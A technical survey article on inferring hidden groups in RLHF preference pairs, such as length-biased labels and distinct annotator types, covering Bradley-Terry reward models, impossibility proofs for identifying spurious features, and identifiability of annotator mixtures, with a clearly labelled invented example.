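# Inferring hidden groups in preference data when bias and annotator labels are missing

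## Preference pairs, hidden groups and what the labels leave out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of the feedback comes as preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. The annotator is usually a person, though some datasets use another model as the judge. A practical reason for this format is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

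A preference label records which response an annotator preferred but not why, and many datasets also omit who the annotator was. The pairs may still fall into groups that matter a lot for training, and researchers have proposed several ways to infer those groups from the labels alone. It is much harder to show that an inferred group corresponds to anything outside the algorithm that produced it.

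### From labels to scores

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then the logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training looks for the scoring function that makes the observed labels most probable, which means minimizing the loss

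$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $y_{w,i}$ is the preferred response in pair $i$ and $y_{l,i}$ the other one. A pair adds little to the loss when the preferred response already scores far higher, and a lot when the model ranks the two the wrong way round. In practice developers take a pretrained language model, swap its final layer for one that outputs a single number, and train the whole on batches of pairs. Only differences in score are learnable, as Liu and colleagues note, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

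Neither formula has a term for the annotator. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, so the model treats everyone's labels as noisy measurements of the same score.

There is also no term for the reason behind the annotator's choice. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a sentence advising the user to check the latest sources, and the annotator preferred it. The preferred answer was both more accurate and longer, so a reward model could fit the label by scoring either property.

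A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but should not decide which response is better. Length is the standard example. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count by Singhal and colleagues in which annotators chose the longer response 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets. Reward models amplify this mild imbalance. Wang and colleagues trained one on a public dataset and scored it on the RM-Bench benchmark, which rewrites responses in plainer and richer styles. The model picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when length and formatting favoured it, but only 42.4% of the time, worse than guessing, when they favoured the wrong answer.

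A pair is bias-conflicting when choosing by the spurious feature would pick the response the annotator rejected. For a bias toward longer responses, these are the pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter one. The term comes from image classification. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) call an example bias-aligned if the unintended rule classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if it does not.

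### An invented example

Suppose a company collects 1,000 preference pairs, each with a longer response, a shorter response and a single label. (The numbers are made up.) "Better" here means "more accurate", and the longer response is better in 800 pairs. Four fifths of the labels come from annotators who want accuracy. The rest come from annotators who want brevity and intend to pick the shorter response every time. Everyone slips on 5% of the labels, by misreading or clicking the wrong button.

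| Who labelled, and which response was more accurate | Labels | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy annotators, longer response | 640 | 608 | 32 |
| Accuracy annotators, shorter response | 160 | 8 | 152 |
| Brevity annotators, longer response | 160 | 8 | 152 |
| Brevity annotators, shorter response | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| All | 1,000 | 626 | 374 |

The company sees only the bottom row and the texts. Two quite different kinds of hidden group lie behind it.

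One kind of hidden group is a set of preference pairs. Researchers who study spurious features usually define a group for each combination of feature and label, as *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does for photographs and text. In preference pairs, the order of the two responses is arbitrary, so these combinations reduce to two groups. The annotator preferred the longer response in 626 pairs and the shorter one in the other 374, which are the bias-conflicting pairs.

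A hidden group can also be an annotator type, which is a class of annotators who share one reward function. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses a finite set of these types. If type $k$ supplies a share $\pi_k$ of the labels and has reward function $r_k$, the pooled probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sum_k \pi_k\,\sigma(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2))$, and in general no single reward function reproduces that sum on every pair.

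The two groupings overlap. Of the 374 labels for the shorter response, 152 come from accuracy annotators who found the shorter answer more accurate, 190 come from brevity annotators, and 32 are slips. If the company wants scores that do not depend on length, it should give more weight to the 152 accuracy labels. The 190 brevity labels are a reason to fit a separate reward function for people who like short answers, and the 32 slips should count for less. A method that gives more weight to every bias-conflicting pair handles the accuracy labels correctly, but it also amplifies the slips and moves the shared score towards the preferences of the brevity annotators, who are a minority.

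Whether length is spurious depends on what someone wants. It is a misleading cue for the accuracy annotators, but it is what the brevity annotators are judging. The "should" in the definition of a spurious feature refers to a standard that the preference pairs do not contain.

With the same labels, even the sign of the length effect depends on what else the model can detect. A Bradley-Terry model with length as its only feature would give the longer response a bonus of about 0.5 points, because that reproduces the overall rate of 62.6%. A model that could also detect accuracy perfectly would add about 2.1 points for accuracy and subtract about 0.9 for length, because it would separate the brevity annotators' influence from the tendency of longer answers to be more accurate, which hides that influence in the first model.

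Real data is messier than the example but contains the same elements. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair, and found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. So annotators lean towards longer answers overall, but individuals differ over how much detail they want. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

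A slip rate of 5% is probably too low. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, reports a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. For preference pairs, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small check in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where the original preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. If every change were an independent random flip, 68% agreement would imply a slip rate of 20%. At that rate, accuracy annotators' slips would make up 128 of the 416 labels for the shorter response in the invented example, nearly a third.

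### What group labels are for

When a dataset has group labels, they are mainly used to keep a model from doing well on average while failing a small group. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group, choosing model parameters $\theta$ to minimize $\max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell_i(\theta)$, where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested it on bird photographs in which the background usually matched the bird; only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy, while group DRO with early stopping reached 93.2% and 86.0%. Early stopping mattered because a large network can fit every training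 example, which brings the worst group's training loss close to zero and leaves the new objective with little effect. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the worst-group loss to preference pairs with known groups. Both methods need a group label on every training example, which is expensive to collect, and the labels have to mark the right groups. In the invented example, group DRO over pairs would protect the bias-conflicting pairs, group DRO over people would protect the brevity annotators, and the resulting reward models would differ.

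### Three states of the data

How far anyone can get without group labels depends on what else the dataset contains.

The least informative case considered here is anonymous pairs, which carry no record of who labelled them. In the 800 pairs where the longer response is more accurate, 77% of the labels favour the longer response, and at least two populations would produce that figure. One is the invented population, with its two types. In the other, everyone has the same mild leaning and picks the longer response with probability 0.77 on each occasion. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add annotators who have no real preference and choose only because the form requires it, and they prove that anonymous binary labels on a given pair cannot in general separate these cases. A method that recovers groups from anonymous pairs must therefore assume something about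 how choices on different pairs are related. Some datasets have given researchers even less information. HelpSteer2 first appeared with only the mean scores of five annotators, and the individual annotations came later, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

Annotator identifiers, even without age, politics or any other trait attached, make the data much more informative because an analyst can compare one person's choices across many pairs. In the example, a brevity annotator picks the shorter response on about 19 of 20 pairs and an accuracy annotator on four or five, so a few dozen labels each would separate them. Real annotators differ less, and many label too few pairs for such a count to be conclusive. Differences in prompts can also confound the comparison, since an annotator whose prompts happened to call for short answers would seem to prefer brevity. Identifiers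 also don't reveal the reason for a pattern. Someone who always picks the shorter response because it is quicker to read leaves the same record as someone who values concision.

In the third state, labels are repeated, so the same person judges the same pair twice. Two different annotators in the example would disagree on 35.4% of the pairs in which the longer response is more accurate, while one annotator asked twice would give different answers on only 9.5%. In the population with one shared mild leaning, both figures would be 35.4%. The gap therefore measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, and Saravanan and colleagues derive the exact relation. This assumes that the two answers are independent given the person's type, which fails if people remember what they chose. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes judgments that depend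 on an annotator's state while working, so two labels given close together could also agree only because the annotator was tired both times.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) chose the datasets for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* partly because more widely used ones rarely have the same person rate the same output more than once.

### Three tests of an inferred group

Once a method has sorted the pairs or the annotators into groups, we can check whether the groups are real in three ways, each requiring scarcer data than the last.

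The easiest check is to compare the groups with labels withheld from both training and tuning, such as the background of each photograph or the type that a simulation assigned to each annotator. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues withheld the group labels from training but used them on a small validation set to choose the settings, so their groups were only partly hidden. Groups can also match one set of withheld labels well without matching another. In the invented example, a first model that had learned only "longer is better" would get exactly the 374 bias-conflicting pairs wrong. Those errors would match the withheld length groups perfectly, but as a guess at which labels came from brevity annotators, they would be right only about half the time.

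Another check is whether the groups predict choices better than a single shared reward model. An analyst fits the groups on some of each annotator's choices and predicts the rest, preferably on new prompts. This check can be used on real people because it doesn't require a list of true groups. It is much weaker with anonymous pairs, because the analyst can't tell which choices came from the same person. Any stable pattern in the choices can also pass, whatever its source, so the annotators who pick the response that is quicker to read would pass easily.

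The most demanding test requires that the grouping persist when the same people answer again and that their values explain it. Groups of pairs should persist too, since a bias-conflicting label that reverses on a second asking may only have been a slip. Annotators can also disagree consistently without differing in values. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who read "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Each could be entirely consistent over time, but the split between them would reflect an ambiguous instruction, which rewriting the question would fix. Distinguishing this from a difference in values takes evidence from outside the labels, such as interviews about how annotators understood the task. Researchers could ask the supposed brevity annotators why they chose as they did, or pay them for the extra reading time and see whether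 they still preferred the shorter answer.

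## Proofs about telling a spurious feature from a valid one

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can, in general, identify spurious features from inputs and labels alone. Their result concerns invariant learning methods, which look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. An environment is a part of the data in which a spurious feature relates to the label differently than elsewhere, as when photographs from one region show different backgrounds. Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as valid features and all other predictive features as spurious.

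### One table with two explanations

Their example has a binary label $Y$ and two binary features. $X_1$ agrees with the label on 75% of examples and $X_2$ on 85%, in these proportions:

| | $X_2$ agrees with the label | $X_2$ disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ agrees with the label | 0.6375 | 0.1125 |
| $X_1$ disagrees | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

Suppose first that $X_1$ causes the label $Y$. $X_1$ is a coin flip, and $Y$ equals $X_1$ with probability 0.75. $Y$ then causes $X_2$, which equals $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in another. Each environment supplies half the data, so $X_2$ agrees with $Y$ 85% of the time overall. The entries in the table are the products 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 and 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

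Now suppose that $X_2$ causes the label. $X_2$ is the coin flip, and $Y$ copies it with probability 0.85. $X_1$ then copies $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, which averages to 0.75. The four products are the same as before, but $X_2$ is now the valid feature and $X_1$ is the spurious one.

Knowing which environment each example came from would distinguish these explanations, but pooling the environments removes that information. If $X_1$ causes the label, its agreement rate is 75% in both environments, while the rate for $X_2$ rises from 80% to 90%. If $X_2$ causes the label, its rate is 85% in both, while the rate for $X_1$ drops from 80% to 70%.

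If an analyst tries to recreate the environments by sorting the examples, which feature looks stable depends entirely on which one the analyst sorts by. Suppose the analyst puts the examples where $X_2$ agrees with the label in one part and the rest in another. $X_2$ then agrees 100% of the time in one part and 0% in the other, while $X_1$ agrees 75% of the time in both, so $X_1$ looks stable. If the analyst instead sorts by whether $X_1$ agrees, $X_2$ agrees 85% of the time in both parts and looks stable.

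### Why more data does not help

Theorem 1 of the paper extends the example to any joint distribution in which the spurious features $X_s$ are related to the label. Some other process always generates the same distribution while counting at least part of $X_s$ among the valid features. For a single valid feature $X_v$, the proof rests on an identity that holds for every distribution:

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

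The right-hand side, read from left to right, gives a procedure for generating the data. It draws $X_s$, then draws the label from $X_s$ plus random noise, and then draws $X_v$ from $X_s$ and the label. This procedure reproduces the data exactly, and in it $X_s$, the formerly spurious feature, causes the label.

A larger sample only gives a better estimate of the joint distribution, which is the same under both explanations. With a million examples, an analyst would know the four proportions in the table to about three decimal places but still could not tell which feature was valid.

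The theorem allows for methods that work on data of a known kind. For example, methods that upweight a first model's errors assume that this model relies mainly on spurious features, and Lin and colleagues think assumptions like this explain past successes. They tested methods without environment labels on two versions of a coloured-digit dataset, with the roles of colour and shape swapped between them, and each method failed on one version. The theorem also doesn't require the rival explanation to be plausible. We can rule out the explanation that a lake in the background turns a bird into a waterbird because we already know it is false, even though we couldn't rule it out from the photographs alone.

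### From the example to preferences

For preference pairs, let $X_1$ record which response is more accurate, $X_2$ which is longer, and $Y$ which one the annotator preferred. Out of 10,000 pairs, the table then gives:

| The preferred response was | Pairs |
|---|---|
| more accurate and longer | 6,375 |
| more accurate and shorter | 1,125 |
| less accurate and longer | 2,125 |
| less accurate and shorter | 375 |

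Both responses normally exist before an annotator chooses between them, so the choice cannot affect their length. In Lin and colleagues' example, by contrast, the label produces the spurious feature. The example therefore doesn't carry over exactly to these annotators, as it would if they judged either accuracy or length, the other were a by-product, and the labels couldn't distinguish the two cases. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a causal model in which the prompt and the responses determine the rewards that a person assigns, and the rewards determine the label. Length is one of the features of a response that can affect its reward.

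Fixing the time order makes the table more informative. If length merely accompanied accuracy, annotators would pick the more accurate response equally often whether it was longer or shorter. They pick it in 94% of the pairs where it is longer (6,375 of 6,750) and in 35% of those where it is shorter (1,125 of 3,250). So either length or something that comes with it, such as detail, affects their choices. A Bradley-Terry model with these two features fits the table exactly and gives 1.1 points for accuracy and 1.7 for length. The time order resolves the ambiguity, but length now looks like a genuine cause, which is probably not the result a developer wanted.

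Kobalczyk and van der Schaar spell out the assumptions this reading needs. One is that no unrecorded trait of the annotators affects both which pairs they see and what they prefer. Data from people who write their own prompts can easily violate this. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive complex answers full of jargon, and also like detailed answers more than other users do. An analyst who ignored expertise would overstate how much detail matters to everyone else. Another assumption is that the relevant features occur in every combination. If the more accurate response were always the longer one, no amount of data could separate the effect of accuracy from that of length.

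### Two meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon, but changing the tide would not change the light. Researchers can settle whether a correlation is causal with an experiment, for example by padding a response without altering its content and seeing whether annotators' choices change.

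Machine learning researchers often use "spurious" differently, as a judgement about what ought to count. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes spurious features as ones that "should not inform the label". For pictures of birds and digits, the two meanings pick out the same features, because the label is a fact about the object in the picture. They can differ for preference labels, which record people's choices, because those choices often depend on things that shouldn't matter.

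Length may therefore be a cause of the labels and still be spurious in the normative sense, which is the sense that matters when a developer decides what to reward. Conversely, a factual error that no annotator notices has no effect on the labels, although it should. The ZIN theorem is about causes, and even an analyst who had identified every cause of the labels would still have to decide which to keep.

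Features that are spurious in the causal sense can also do serious harm. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that reward models trained with non-causal distractor features predicted held-out preferences accurately but produced poor behaviour once a policy optimized them. Held-out preferences from the same source usually contain the same correlations as the training data, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that a reward model hasn't learned spurious features.

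### Biases that all annotators share

If every annotator favours longer responses to the same degree, then length affects choices in the same way in every environment. Invariant learning penalizes features whose relation to the label changes between environments, so it does not penalize length. Searching differently for environments would not help, because splitting the pairs by date, topic or annotator gives parts that all contain the same bias.

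Chen, Xiong and colleagues prove that when a spurious feature predicts the label in the same way in every group, the best predictor that meets the invariance requirement uses that feature alongside the valid ones. Their proof assumes that the label produces the spurious feature. The preference case is simpler because the spurious feature directly causes the label, and a direct cause that works the same way in every group is invariant by definition.

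They also give an example with two spurious features, where splitting the data into a majority and a minority exposes the stronger feature but leaves the predictor dependent on the weaker one. In preference data, a split that removed a bias towards length might similarly leave a bias towards bullet points.

An analyst who knows the true environments still needs the spurious features to shift between them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of this shift with a quantity $\gamma$. When $\gamma = 0$, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the valid part of the input. In one version of the paper's linear model, when the shifts cover every spurious direction, the required sample size is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so doubling $\gamma$ cuts it to a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful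 than many similar ones. The paper also constructs cases in which an exhaustive search would find the valid feature from a manageable amount of data, but no fast algorithm could if a related search problem is as hard as the paper assumes.

Requiring invariance can also penalize valid features. Annotators may care more about accuracy in answers to medical questions than in poems, and a method that penalizes such variation would penalize accuracy. Stability is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature is valid. To remove a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, a developer needs a standard free of that bias, such as verified answers, or has to decide that length will earn no reward.

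### How auxiliary variables restore identification

Where spurious features do vary, extra information about each example can stand in for the missing environment labels. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. It learns a function $\rho$ that assigns each example to one of $K$ environments on the basis of $Z$ alone, and trains the predictor against that split:

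$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ selects features, $\omega$ is one predictor for all the data, and $\omega_k$ is a predictor fitted only to environment $k$. $R$ is the overall loss, $R_k$ is the contribution of environment $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The bracket measures how much $R_k$ would fall if environment $k$ had its own predictor, which is zero if the selected features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. Training picks the split that makes these reductions as large as possible, and the features that keep them small under that split.

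Two conditions on $Z$ decide whether this works:

1. Once the valid features are known, no split based on $Z$ adds information about the label. Formally, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label.
2. For each spurious feature, at least one split based on $Z$ changes how that feature relates to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that the conditions are sufficient under technical assumptions, such as that every feature carries some information of its own. The conditions are also necessary for the method, because without condition 1 it can discard valid features, and without condition 2 it can keep spurious ones. The proofs cover selection among given features and linear combinations of them. They don't cover reward models that read text, so for preference data the conditions are only guidance.

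Condition 1 rules out any $Z$ that directly causes the label or directly results from it. It also rules out splits that can depend freely on the label, including those the environment inference algorithm produces. In the table above, sorting by whether $X_1$ agreed with the label made $X_1$ look unstable whether or not it was valid.

The paper's experiments illustrate both conditions. In one, a model had to detect smiles in photographs where smiling correlated with gender. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy on the worst test set. ZIN did no better with one auxiliary attribute, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, among them youth and eyeglasses. A method that received the gender labels reached 75.0%. In another experiment, which classified land cover from satellite data, location worked better than climate as the auxiliary variable (66.1% against 62.5% on unseen African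 sites). Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that climate itself helps to predict land cover, which breaks condition 1.

### Candidates in preference data

A preference dataset might record the model that wrote each response, the date, the source of the prompt or the annotator's identity. If it contains only texts and labels, the analyst would have to rely on properties of the texts.

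The model that wrote each response is probably the best candidate. If annotators don't see its name, it can influence their choice only through the text. Models also differ in how closely length tracks accuracy, so condition 2 may hold. Using the model this way could expose a correlation between length and choice that isn't causal. It would not remove length if annotators do respond to it, because accuracy and length would jointly affect their choice in the same way for every model.

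Dates are suitable only if annotators apply the same standards throughout. A change in the instructions, or fatigue late in a session, would affect choices directly.

Annotator identity is the most useful record for revealing different kinds of annotator, but it is clearly unsuitable for finding spurious features in this way, because a person's tastes are among the causes of the choice. In the invented population, accuracy annotators pick the more accurate response 95% of the time and the longer response 77% of the time. Brevity annotators pick them 23% and 5% of the time, respectively. Splitting by annotator therefore makes both features look unstable and leaves neither to keep.

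### Attempts to weaken the conditions

Condition 1 is hard to check because it refers to the valid features, which the analyst is trying to find. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, replace it with a condition that can be checked from the data. They look for parts of the input that are statistically independent of the label and use those to infer environments. Their proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, so no influences cancel out by coincidence.

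Preference pairs violate that assumption. Once the analyst shuffles the order of the two responses, the label "first response preferred" has a 50% chance of being true for every annotator, topic and date. All of these variables therefore pass the independence test, even annotator identity, which strongly affects how people choose. This means the test can't separate suitable auxiliary variables from unsuitable ones.

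Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, studied the same problem for graphs, such as molecules drawn as networks of atoms. Their counterexample builds each graph from a valid piece and a spurious piece. The valid piece mismatches the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious piece mismatches it 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled, both pieces mismatch the label 20% of the time, and swapping them leaves the data unchanged. Any algorithm that infers environments from the pooled data must therefore fail in one of the two cases, when the first piece is the valid one or when the second is.

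Chen, Bian and colleagues then propose two minimal assumptions that need no auxiliary variable. The spurious piece's relation to the label must vary between environments while the valid piece's does not, and the two pieces must never be equally informative about the label. The second assumption doesn't by itself resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, although Chen, Bian and colleagues write that it does. If $X_1$ is valid, it agrees with the label 75% of the time, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. If $X_2$ is valid, it agrees 85% of the time, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Both explanations satisfy both assumptions and produce the same table. The theorem behind their method, GALA, also requires the training data to be divided into subsets in which the spurious piece behaves differently enough. Any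 rule that uses only the pooled data would divide it identically under both explanations, so this condition must fail for one of them unless outside information guides the split.

On synthetic graphs where the valid piece agreed with the label 70% of the time and the spurious piece 90%, GALA reached 72.5% accuracy, against 46.2% for the best competing method. It also did well when the valid piece agreed with the label more often than the spurious one. But no two of the four synthetic datasets differed only in having these rates swapped, so the experiments did not test the case in the impossibility proofs.

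## Proofs about recovering types of annotators

Anonymous pairs also allow rival explanations when the hidden groups are types of annotators. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give the simplest case. In their model each annotator has a vector of weights $\beta$, one for each feature of a response, and scores response $y$ to prompt $x$ as the weighted sum $\beta^\top\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists the feature values. Half of the annotators have weights $b$ and the other half have the opposite weights $-b$. If $d$ is the difference in features between two responses, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

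$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(b^\top d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-b^\top d)=\tfrac12$$

because $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. Every pair splits 50/50, whatever $b$ is.

If half of the annotators want long answers and the other half want short ones just as strongly, their labels look like coin flips. The labels would look the same if the two groups disagreed about formality instead, or if nobody had any preference. Labels from a million new annotators would still split 50/50, so they would not help distinguish these cases.

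### What cancels and what survives

Tastes can also cancel in part. Suppose they follow some distribution $f(\beta)$. The logistic function equals $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(z/2)$, and tanh changes sign when its argument does, so the probability of preferring the first response is

$$P(d)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14\int \tanh\!\big(\tfrac12\beta^\top d\big)\,\big[f(\beta)-f(-\beta)\big]\,d\beta$$

The labels depend only on how many more people have a given taste than have the opposite one. Suppose 60% of annotators favour the longer response by two points and 40% favour the shorter one by two points. The longer response then gets 57.6% of the labels, the same share it would get if 20% favoured it by two points and the other 80% were indifferent.

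Economists encountered this problem earlier. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) splits the distribution of tastes into an odd part, $(f(b)-f(-b))/2$, and an even part, $(f(b)+f(-b))/2$, and shows that the even part can't be recovered from choices between two options. In that model, a person picks an option whenever its net utility is positive, so the cancellation isn't specific to the logistic function.

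The average taste can still be recovered. For two responses that differ very little, $P(d)$ is close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\bar\beta^\top d$, where $\bar\beta$ is the average weight vector, so enough pairs of near-identical responses would determine $\bar\beta$. But the spread of tastes is lost. The two opposed camps have the same average as a population of indifferent people and differ from it only in variance.

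The problem also goes away if nobody's taste is the exact opposite of anyone else's. *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model* (2011) describes an earlier estimator that assumes all tastes lie in one unknown hemisphere, so there is some combination of features that everyone likes at least a little. Then $f(-\beta)$ is zero wherever $f(\beta)$ is positive, and the bracket is enough to reconstruct $f$. This assumption is plausible for some preference data, since it holds if everyone at least slightly prefers a correct answer to an otherwise identical wrong one. It also holds for the invented population of accuracy and brevity annotators, since both types lean towards a response that is more accurate and shorter.

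Even then, the evidence for separate types is fragile, because it lies in the exact shape of the curve $P(d)$. Suppose half of the annotators give a feature a weight of 0.5 and the other half give it a weight of 1.5. Together they pick the response with more of the feature 72.0%, 84.2% and 90.3% of the time when the responses differ by one, two and three units. If all the annotators instead had a weight of 1.05 and chose at random on 12% of the labels, the rates would be 71.2%, 84.4% and 90.4%. An analyst who assumed pure Bradley-Terry noise would find two types in this second dataset, although it has only one.

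The linear form of the scores also matters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that without it, anonymous preferences do not determine even the average reward. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer the first of two responses by 1.5 points and 40% prefer the second by 3.7. The labels split 50/50, although the second response is better by about 0.6 points on average. The paper shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, ranks responses by Borda count rather than by average reward. A response's Borda count is the rate at which it beats a randomly drawn alternative. This gives a mild preference almost as much weight as a strong one when both produce fairly consistent labels.

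### Mixtures over a fixed set of items

Statisticians have more encouraging results for data in which many people compare the same few items, such as films. They fit mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, in which each type of annotator has its own score for every item and the scores don't depend on features of the items. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

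Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) settled the case of two types in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*. With at least five items, the exact probabilities for all pairs determine each type's share and scores, up to swapping the names of the types, except at a set of parameter values with measure zero (generic identifiability). Counting equations suggests why five items are needed. With $n$ items, each type has $n-1$ free scores, so the scores and the share of the first type make $2n-1$ unknowns. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pair probabilities gives one equation. Four items therefore give seven unknowns and six equations, while five items give nine unknowns and ten equations.

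Counting equations and unknowns doesn't prove that the solution is unique, because nonlinear equations can have several solutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrote the equations as polynomials and used software to check one case with five items. The only solutions were the true one and the same solution with the group labels swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to almost all other cases with five items, and a proof by induction covers larger sets.

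Opposed tastes are among the exceptions. With five items, the possible parameter values form a nine-dimensional space. The populations in which one type's scores are exactly the negatives of the other's form a five-dimensional surface inside it, with four free scores and one share. The surface has no volume, so the counterexample doesn't contradict the theorem. But real populations near the surface can also cause trouble, because quite different mixtures there give almost the same probabilities, and telling them apart may take an enormous sample. Zhang and colleagues set aside questions of sample size and computation and leave mixtures of more than two types for later work.

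The setting is also very different from most preference data. To apply the theorem to a prompt, a developer would need many annotators to compare all ten pairs of five responses to it, and the result would hold only for that prompt. Pooling prompts requires an assumption about how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another, such as the linear model's assumption that prompts share features.

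Recovering types takes fewer items when annotators give rankings. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best item, then of the best of the rest, and so on. Zhang and colleagues prove that two-type mixtures of this model are generically identifiable with four or more items, as are mixtures in which people only name their favourite of three. Earlier researchers had already proved identifiability for more than two types from full rankings. Their proofs used the fact that a ranking contains several comparisons by one person, whereas two anonymous comparisons may come from different people.

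### Disagreement on a single pair

Saravanan and colleagues assume nothing about scores or features and treat each pair separately. Code a label as $+1$ if the annotator chose the first response and $-1$ if the annotator chose the second. An annotator of type $z$ would give an average label of $m(z)$ if asked many times, and has no preference on a share $a(z)$ of those occasions. Three quantities then describe the population:

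- average preference $\mu$, the mean of $m(z)$ over annotators
- persistent disagreement $\tau$, the variance of $m(z)$ over annotators
- hidden indifference $\alpha$, the mean of $a(z)$, which covers ties, refusals and responses that a person cannot compare

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people who have no preference but must choose flip a fair coin. The first response then gets a share $(1+\mu)/2$ of the labels, so anonymous labels determine $\mu$. They determine nothing else, because for every pair of values with

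$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

some population produces exactly the same labels. The limits come from the fact that someone who is indifferent on a share $a$ of occasions can't have an average label larger than $1-a$ in size.

For the invented pairs in which the longer response was more accurate, 77% of the labels favoured it, so $\mu=0.54$. Hidden indifference could be between 0 and 0.46. If it were 0, persistent disagreement could be between 0 and 0.71. In the example, hidden indifference is actually 0 and persistent disagreement is 0.52.

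Repeated labels determine $\tau$. Two labels from different annotators disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$. If both come from one annotator of type $z$, the probability is $(1-m(z)^2)/2$, and its average over annotators is $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$. Subtracting gives

$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

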